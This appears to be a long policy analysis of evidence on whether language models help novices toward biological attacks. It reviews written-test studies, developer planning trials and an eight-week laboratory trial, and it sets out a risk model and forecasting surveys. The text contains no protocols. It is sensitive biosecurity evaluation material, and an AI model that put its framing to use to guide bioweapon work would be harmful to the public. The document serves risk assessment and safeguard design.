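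This argument has some historical support. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, wrote in his memoir that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had ended its offensive programme more than twenty years earlier. His belief helps explain why Soviet scientists were willing to do the work, though it is weaker evidence of why their leaders ordered it.

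Paxton's argument is weakest where it moves from fear of American AI to an interest in biological weapons. He offers no evidence that China has changed its view of American intentions, and a nuclear power that felt threatened would have more dependable ways to respond than biological weapons. Fear might more plausibly lead a state to expand its biological defences. But defensive laboratories also study dangerous pathogens, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could show a worried rival what the work is for.

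## Do language models help novices on written biology tasks?

Most of the argument assumes that models help untrained people at least a little, even if specialists gain more. The cheapest way to check this is to give volunteers biology questions, or ask them to plan an attack on paper, and let only some of them use a model. In 2023 and 2024, such studies found no clear benefit. By 2025, novices with models could match experts on some exam questions, but in a trial published in late 2026, most novices still could not write a plan that earned any points.

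### Two early studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND experiment in which twelve teams of three people each planned a biological attack. Each team worked on one of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The experiment used two models from the summer of 2023, identified only as LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend at most 80 hours.

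Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores, so a low score on one side reduced it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets 3 instead of 5.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big 64% of the time. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, so the exercise could have missed a modest benefit. But even a gain of 0.8 would leave the average plan far short of 7, the lowest score for a plan without significant flaws.

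RAND suggested that each team include somebody with biology experience, so this result is not really about novices. Two extra teams had a model but no biologists and little experience with language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last out of 15. No similar team worked with the internet alone, so there is no way to tell whether the models helped them. The best plan came from another extra team, whose members were expert users of language models, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of scientific papers. The makeup of a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model.

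Participants' impressions of how much the models helped were a poor guide to the quality of their plans. One team said LLM B had given them the information they needed, but their plan was the second worst of all. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its teams' scores reflect its refusals as well as its knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial using GPT-4. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each person did five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

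GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. These results don't show that experts gain more, because OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions without refusing. The students were also not quite novices. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected.

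Critics objected to the statistics. OpenAI had measured five outcomes on five tasks, and at the usual 5% threshold, 20 tests of a useless model will show, on average, one "significant" benefit. OpenAI therefore applied a correction that raises the threshold for significance. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the result would have been significant without it. Such corrections are normal practice, but they reduce false alarms by making real effects easier to miss, and in a safety test a missed effect may do more harm than a false alarm. Walsh also thinks OpenAI and RAND both overstated their conclusions. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, but it had tested only whether they improve a plan for one.

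Neither RAND nor OpenAI considered the question settled. RAND later published Brent and McKelvey's warning. In June 2025, OpenAI told reporters that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level, and Fortune (2025) described the worry as being about people with little or no scientific expertise. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* argues that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

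### The Virology Capabilities Test

Scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test are one reason the mood has changed. Each question lists four to ten statements about a practical laboratory problem, and a person or model gets credit only for picking all the true statements and none of the false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand.

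This scoring makes the experts' average of 22% look worse than it is, and it magnifies improvements. If a question has six unrelated statements and someone judges each one correctly 80% of the time, they will get the whole question right only 26% of the time. At 90% per statement, their score doubles to 53%, roughly where the leading models are. So a model can score more than twice as high as a virologist by making about half as many mistakes, which is still impressive, particularly since the experts could look things up.

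Virologists know much less about other specialities than their own, so an average score could be unfair to them. SecureBio therefore matched questions to each expert's speciality. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that even on these matched questions, a leading 2025 model outscored 94% of the experts.

Models that anyone can download have since reached similar scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by a company that releases its models' weights, compares 13 open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%. Reflection's own Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%, compared with 21.1% for the experts. Restricting access to a few companies' models therefore no longer prevents people from obtaining a model that scores this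 high, whatever such a score means for security.

Results on other written tests are more mixed. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on the company's questions about errors in published protocols. That is slightly above the 42% scored by the median scientist with a PhD, but below the 54% that OpenAI uses as its expert baseline.

### Novices with several models and plenty of time

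All those scores came from models working alone. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, including the virology test. Some novices could use a range of models, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The others could use the internet but had to avoid all AI, including the summaries in Google's search results.

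The researchers defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions over two months, with models on one task and without them on the next. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a long exercise in virus design.

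Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 5.1% for novices without models. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4%. Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate across all the tasks (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The headline figure of 4.16 is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds, which compare right answers with wrong ones. Novices without models got about 5% of the answers right, or one right answer for every 19 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about four right answers for every 19 wrong ones, an accuracy of roughly 18%. Zhang and colleagues report an actual accuracy of just over 17%. Novices with models were therefore about 3.4 times as accurate as those without, a gain of 12 percentage points, but they still got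 about five out of six answers wrong.

The ratio is large partly because the novices' initial accuracy was so low. The same odds ratio would raise accuracy from 50% to 81%, an increase of only 1.6 times. All-or-nothing scoring also makes the ratio larger. On a question with six statements, accuracy on the whole question rises from 5.1% to 27.7% if accuracy on each statement rises from about 61% to 81%. That improvement is substantial and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio does not mean that four times as many novices could complete a project.

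The one exception was the virus design exercise, where novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone in that exercise received the published paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the key source. If they are right, models help novices on written tasks in good part by showing them what to read. That fits SecureBio's argument about search engines and suggests that models help less when someone already has the right paper. However, the exercise had other problems, including a section missing from the participants' instructions.

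The novices also outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the virology test and 41.3% to 31% on the pathogen test, but only 25.3% to 32.5% on molecular biology. The comparison favored the novices, who had models and 90 minutes or more, while the experts had no models and spent 15 to 30 minutes on a question. Experts with the same models and time might have outscored both groups.

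Models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, almost double the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. The novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. But a few participants had found some of those questions online, and the researchers stopped that part early.

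So on many of these tasks, a novice would have scored higher by copying the best model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so the measured benefit may grow simply because users learn to trust them. I think the result also shows a limit of the method. When a model alone beats a novice using a model, the score mostly measures the model, and we can't tell from it how much the novice understood. That matters a great deal if the novice then has to use the answer, though hardly at all if the task ends with writing it.

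The novices were also bad at telling when they were right. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. Models improved people's judgement, but not nearly enough for anyone to rely on it. A confident mistake that loses one question in an exam might waste weeks in a long project.

### Planning trials by developers and the UK institute

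Writing a plan is harder than answering a set of questions, because one bad step can ruin the plan. Anthropic has run several planning trials and reports them in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In the trial for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for people who had Opus 4. The result was one reason Anthropic put the model under stricter safeguards. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. A couple of unusually able people can shift the average a lot in a group that small. Anthropic had also reported that in a trial earlier in 2025, even the best plan contained critical mistakes and would have failed.

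Its later trials tested trained biologists. Scientists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 to plan how to reconstruct a virus scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD biologists averaged 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, a statistically significant gain, though graders judged no plan fully viable. That is a ratio of 1.7, but with an average of 0.37 without a model, the ratio could not have exceeded 2.7, because the maximum score is 1. Uplift ratios for experts therefore can't be compared with those for novices, who can start near zero, triple their score and still have a bad plan.

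The UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell models, also found that they help with written work. In 2025 it reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. As with the ratio of 4.16, how worrying this is depends on how many non-experts succeed without a model. The institute also found that models outperformed PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting, and that models with search and coding tools were increasingly able to design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Plasmid design may be the desk-based task where models help novices most, because an agent can check much of its own work in software and does not need the user to notice mistakes.

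Reflection AI's trial of Beam is the most recent, and its results look quite different. The company recruited 20 people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and none knew which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a past pandemic virus, and an expert marked the plans against 14 weighted pass-or-fail criteria.

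Nine of the ten novices with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The trial does show that a typical novice with either model scored zero after five hours, but it does not fully support Reflection AI's conclusion, because it had no group with only the internet and so could not measure uplift.

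Kimi K3 scored 60% and Beam 61% on the pathogen test, about double the experts' 31%, so it is surprising that almost everyone who relied on them for a whole plan failed completely. Part of the reason may be that Beam refuses more dangerous requests, but that would not explain the eight zeros with Kimi. More likely, people with no scientific education did not know what a complete plan should contain, so they did not know what to ask for. Anthropic's participants in 2025 did much better with an older model, but they had a different task, different graders and in some cases more scientific training, so the two trials do not contradict each other.

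The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the averages, because the wider-pool argument depends on only a few such people. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, a range far too wide to be useful. It is also unclear whether that participant scored well because of the model or would have done well using library sources alone. Researchers would probably learn more from interviewing the high scorers and giving them a second task without the model than from testing another 20 participants.

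### Graders, volunteers and baselines

All these trials depend on graders' judgments of written answers. In RAND's exercise, the experts lowered their scores by an average of more than half a point after discussing the plans together, over twice the difference between teams with and without a model. Graders may also be marking the model's prose. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer, more detailed answers, but it could not tell whether they had found more information or only written more down. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the answers written with models were also longer, and slightly less clear. Strict marking can instead understate what people know. Walsh points out that under OpenAI's rubric, someone who missed an early step but got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

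Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for a good answer, which removed the temptation to cheat but also a reason to persist. A real attacker might work for months, consult other people and try again after a failure, so a five-hour session could understate what a determined novice would achieve. But participants who pass a company's vetting and turn up on time may also be better organised than the average would-be attacker. Nobody knows which difference is larger. The participants also never had to obtain materials, avoid the police or make anything work, and only hands-on trials can test whether novices could make anything work.

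The baseline is also changing. In 2023, "the internet" meant a search engine and the pages it found. By 2025, researchers had to forbid ordinary Google features to keep a comparison group from using AI, and by late 2026 anyone could download a model that outscored virologists on their own test. Comparing AI users with people who use no AI still measures what AI as a whole has added, which is what a threat assessment needs. Reflection AI was deciding whether to release one more model, Beam, so it compared Beam with what people could already download.

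## Does the help carry over to laboratory work?

By early 2025, language models were outscoring most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains that nobody knew how much models with such scores would help a novice do laboratory work. The few hands-on studies at the time were very small or very short. METR therefore helped Active Site run a much larger study in the summer of 2025, which is still the best evidence on the question.

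### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices around Boston for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They defined a novice as someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. As a group, the participants had less training than the "non-experts" in some developers' thresholds, but more background in biology than the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' desk study.

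An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available to them partway through the study. Firewalls blocked the second group from using AI, including AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

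Participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The five tasks were accurate pipetting, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into plasmids (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", which stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

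Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended, but before they knew which group anyone was in. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Kathleen Vogel, whose research on the poliovirus laboratory is part of the sceptics' evidence, was also on the board.

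### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference means very little, because one more success with models and one fewer without would have reversed it, to 6.5% against 5.3%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

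The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The internet group had five successes, and the group with models would have needed about 13 to show a statistically significant gain. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

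The researchers had planned for much easier tasks. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people would complete the sequence without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% without models and 27% with them. Both predictions greatly overestimated what novices could do, with or without models.

The trial is more informative about percentage-point differences than about ratios. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7, which excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected. The trial does not exclude the ratio they expected, which was a little over two. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring for a government worried about what a typical science student could do with a mid-2025 model in eight weeks, but much less informative about whether a tiny number of successes might double.

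Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which used the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others and allowed for some people being better than others at all the tasks. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (It is a coincidence that both intervals end at 2.62.) Under the model, the probability that the effect was positive was 85.5%.

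The 1.4-fold gain is the best single estimate from the trial, but Hong and colleagues added the analysis after the main result, and they extrapolated to a "typical task" from only five. The figure also can't be multiplied by itself for each task in a project. For the three core tasks, that would give a gain of nearly threefold, while the same Bayesian model puts the gain for the whole core sequence at about 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The gain probably failed to compound because models did not help with cloning and because people who succeeded at one task often succeeded at another.

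### Which tasks the models helped with

The results for single tasks are more revealing, because more people succeeded at them.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
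| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, though the one for cell culture comes close. People with models also succeeded at cell culture significantly sooner, by about six days on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, which is also a significant difference. But this last comparison is weaker because it excludes people who dropped out, and dropping out was not random.

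Cell culture also produced the result that least fits the sceptics' view. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, so people can apparently learn some of what biologists call tacit knowledge quite well from video. Over 80% of each group failed at cloning, part of which is done at a computer.

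Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of people with language models than without them reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further. Most likely, they helped novices start and make progress, but eight weeks was too short for many of them to finish.

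People who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Of the people with models, 40% never uploaded a picture. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The tasks were easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they did each task separately instead of carrying their own product from one to the next. But they could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue after the eighth week. The models were also plain chatbots, without the specialised biology software that an agent can now run.

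### Bad hands or bad advice?

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to check the obvious explanation for the cloning result, that novices had good instructions but lacked the skill to carry them out. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focused on a step that needs no manual skill. Before cloning, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set supplied by the trial, and a suitable method for joining them.

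Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of these as choosing correctly, and 12 of the 56 (21%) went on to make both plasmids. By that count, the other 44 had the right materials but failed at the laboratory work.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out what each person had put together in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination, including the four whom Hong and colleagues had already counted as wrong. Another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

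The number of successes is the same in the new count, but more of the failures are now traced to choosing materials than to work at the bench. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 4 had chosen wrongly and 44 had failed at the bench in the original count, compared with 31 and 17 in the new one. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had likewise reported that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request sooner than the internet group but got it right at a similar rate.

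This matters for forecasting because developers can correct bad advice by releasing a better model, whereas a novice's manual skills improve only with practice. If all 60 people had received a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, the trial would have shown a substantial benefit for cloning instead of none, with about 25 successes, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% in the internet group.

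That figure is probably too high, because the 29 people with a workable plan were not a random sample. They had either asked better questions or noticed when an answer was wrong, and people who do that are likely to be more careful in the laboratory too. If the other 31 had succeeded at half the rate, the total would have been about 18, or 23%. Even the 41% is uncertain, since 12 successes among 29 people are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

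The recoding also came after the result was known. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the step because they expected models to be good at it and because the notebooks made it easy to check, so it may not be typical of the other tasks. Counting only the last attempt could also mislead, because someone who started with the right combination, failed through clumsiness and switched to a wrong one would be counted as having chosen badly. The counts cover only people with models, so they don't show whether the internet group chose any better. SecureBio had already argued against the idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier, though its interpretation is easier to dispute than the notebooks are.

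Poor prompts probably caused some of the bad advice. The mid-2025 models did much worse when a prompt was poor, and novices write many poor prompts. Brent and McKelvey, who knew what to ask, had judged even 2024 models accurate on a different task. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and are less affected by poor prompts. If so, novices stand to gain more from the improvement than experts, who could already ask good questions. But the study tested only the models' advice, and nobody gave the corrected advice to a new group of novices to see how many could use it.

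### Practical judgement in 2026 models

When a task supplies a set of options, there is a right answer that a model can work out. Much laboratory work involves messier decisions, such as whether a strange result is real and what to try next. Developers and start-ups have recently begun to test models on these decisions.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on the same day as the reanalysis, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because older tests often use charts and images that scientists had picked out for their papers, while ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments and conflicting observations. A novice would mostly need help with this messier data. OpenAI finds that GPT-6 Astra improves on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes where models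 still fall short.

Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI developers, tested decisions more directly in *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench that Zhang and colleagues used. Its 20 tasks are built from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives everything the laboratory knew at the time and has to commit to a next step. Graders then check its answer against about 20 criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

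The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about two-fifths of the criteria. The five agents in the test were better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. On average, they met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required a choice, a commitment or a ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

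Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra five decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding a one-sentence hint to each. Each hint pointed to evidence the model already had, without giving the answer. The model got all five right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed an experiment that would distinguish a cause from something merely correlated with the effect, but had ranked it second. The hint for that task was to put such an experiment first.

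A trained scientist could supply these hints from experience, but a novice would not know that the model needed them. The result therefore supports the view that the same model gives more help to people who already have some expertise. However, the evidence is limited to one run per hint and to five decisions that Reilly and colleagues picked themselves.

The 40% score is also hard to interpret. Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, which lowers scores. They give no score for human experts, who might not agree with the original laboratory's decisions either. Drug discovery is open-ended, whereas someone reproducing a known result can follow a published route and needs good judgement mainly when something goes wrong. The company also sells tasks like these to developers, so it benefits if the models seem to have a weakness that more data could fix.

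The choice of task can greatly change how capable a model appears. In OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit on 99 problems in medicinal chemistry, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5%. OpenAI drew these problems from published research, and they involve no laboratory work, so the scores are not comparable with LabBench. But GPT-6 Astra again did worse at selecting compounds than at explaining the evidence about them.

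Models may be improving faster at spotting mistakes in someone's physical work. The research group Epoch AI gave models 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, along with the official instructions, and asked them to find any mistakes. According to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, a Chinese news report on the test, the leading model scored 28% in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 80% in September 2026. A laboratory novice could use this kind of help, and the participants of 2025 had little of it. However, mistakes are easier to find in furniture than in laboratory work, because the manual shows what each stage should look like and a misplaced part is visible, while a contaminated dish or a degraded sample may look normal.

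### A trial that could settle the matter

There seems to be no published hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as yet to come. Until such a trial is published, any estimate of how much current models help with laboratory work is extrapolated, either from a trial of models that are now more than a year old or from tests that involved no laboratory work.

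Repeating the 2025 trial with newer models would not be enough. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, each group would need roughly 320 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 1,600 to detect a rise by a factor of 1.4. Few laboratories could take even 320 per group. Easier tasks would make an effect easier to detect, but the results would be less informative about real work. Keeping the tasks hard and giving people more time would be better. If six months of practice raised the success rate without AI to 30%, about 160 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to 45%. A longer trial would also be more realistic.

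The most useful change would be to add a third group alongside the people with only the internet and those with a current model that does not refuse. This group could put written questions to human experts, who would answer in text as a nearly perfect chatbot might. The tasks it still could not do would be a fair measure of how much depends on manual skill and tacit knowledge. The gap between this group and the people with a model would show how much of the failure comes from the model's bad advice. The 2025 trial did not cleanly separate these two causes, so SecureBio and RAND had to reconstruct the answer from notebooks.

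Several other features would be cheap by comparison:

- Staff who do not know who is in which group should record each person's choice of materials and method at every attempt, in all three groups.
- Participants should carry a harmless stand-in through the whole sequence themselves, starting with a mock catalogue from which they order what they need.
- They should be free to study at home and should have weeks, not hours, to learn how to use a model well.
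- The researchers should say in advance how large a gain would count as meaningful, so that nobody can reinterpret a small one later.
- Anyone who does exceptionally well should repeat the work, to show whether it was luck.

Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. The 2025 trial ended in August, Hong and colleagues published the results the following February, and the reanalysis took another nine months. Medical researchers handle a similar problem with standing trials, which keep recruiting and add new treatments as they appear. A government could fund a laboratory that recruits novices every few months and gives them the strongest model at the time.

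Having three groups would also make the result easier to act on. If people with written access to experts still mostly fail, better models will not help novices much, and the sceptics are right that hands-on skill is the barrier. If those people succeed but people with a model do not, the barrier is the quality of the advice, and governments should expect that barrier to fall as models improve. If both groups succeed at about the same rate, and much more often than the internet group, the barrier has already gone for this kind of work.

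## How likely is an attack, and how far do controls reduce the risk?

Even a well-designed laboratory trial measures only part of the path to an attack. A government also needs to know how many people might try, whether they could get materials and what else might stop them. Peppin and colleagues asked for this kind of analysis in 2024. Epoch AI points out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the developers' evaluations leave out physical bottlenecks.

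### From a measured gain to a number of attacks

The simplest way to combine the stages is to multiply them:

expected attacks a year = people with intent × share able to plan × share who obtain materials × share who produce and release

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack each year. Of these, 1% can make a workable plan, 5% of those planners obtain the materials, and 2% of the people with materials produce and release an agent. Each share counts only the people who completed the previous stage, so the expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year, or an average of one per century.

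If AI quadruples the number of people able to plan an attack, the expected rate rises to 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 25 years. The chance of at least one attack in a decade rises from about 10% to 33%. If tighter screening then cuts the share who obtain materials from 5% to 1.25%, the rate returns to 0.01, even though the model is as helpful as before. A government may therefore be able to offset a capability it can't prevent if it has real control over another stage.

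The formula also shows how a trial result affects a risk estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were about 3.4 times as accurate on written tasks. Hong and colleagues' Bayesian estimate was that models multiplied performance on the core laboratory sequence by about 1.3. If the first figure applied to planning and the second to production, the invented 0.01 would rise to 0.044. Given the uncertainty in the laboratory estimate alone, the result could be anywhere from 0.023 to 0.080.

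It is doubtful that exam answers or laboratory tasks show whether someone could carry out an attack. Answering exam questions is different from planning an attack, and the laboratory tasks were harmless ones for which staff supplied the materials.

The absolute numbers are also unreliable. If an analyst overestimates each of the four terms by a factor of three, the result is 81 times too high. Comparisons are more reliable, because quadrupling one term quadruples the result whatever the other terms are. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing between controls than for predicting attacks.

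### Where the multiplication breaks down

AI may affect several of the factors that determine how likely an attack is. It could encourage more people to try, as Guerra's idea of "motivational barriers" implies, and also help them find suppliers and troubleshoot. Small gains at every stage can then raise the likelihood of an attack more than a large gain at one stage.

| Invented case | People with intent | Able to plan | Obtain materials | Produce and release | Attacks a year |
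|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0.01 |
| AI quadruples planning | 1,000 | 4% | 5% | 2% | 0.04 |
| The same, with tighter screening | 1,000 | 4% | 1.25% | 2% | 0.01 |
| AI doubles every term | 2,000 | 2% | 10% | 4% | 0.16 |

The formula can also exaggerate the effect of AI, because the people whom a model newly enables to plan are probably worse at everything else. In the example, ten people could plan without AI and thirty more can plan with it. If the newcomers are only a tenth as likely to succeed at production, they add 0.003 attacks a year instead of 0.03, and the total rises by 30% instead of 300%. This is the sceptics' argument in numbers, and it fails if the same model also makes the newcomers competent in the laboratory.

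Attackers also adapt to controls. Suppose screening blocks three-quarters of the people who try to order materials, but half of those blocked find another supplier. The number who obtain materials then falls by only 37.5%, and the annual figure falls from 0.04 to 0.025 instead of to 0.01. Some people may switch from biological weapons to bombs, which would reduce biological attacks without making the public much safer.

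Finally, the formula counts attacks, not deaths. It treats a few contaminated letters and a pandemic as one attack each, but a control that does nothing to stop the letters could still be very valuable if it makes a pandemic less likely.

### What forecasters expect

Since nobody can observe most of these terms, researchers have asked people to estimate the overall risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The researchers asked both groups how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

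The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It rose to 1.5% assuming AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's virology test by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Assuming instead that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25% without new controls and 0.4% with them, so they expected the controls to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

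The 0.4% forecast depends on controls stricter than anything governments have adopted. According to *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's short memo on the survey, it assumes that frontier models are closed-weight and have safeguards against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. Neither condition holds in late 2026, so the forecast is a poor guide to how safe current policy is.

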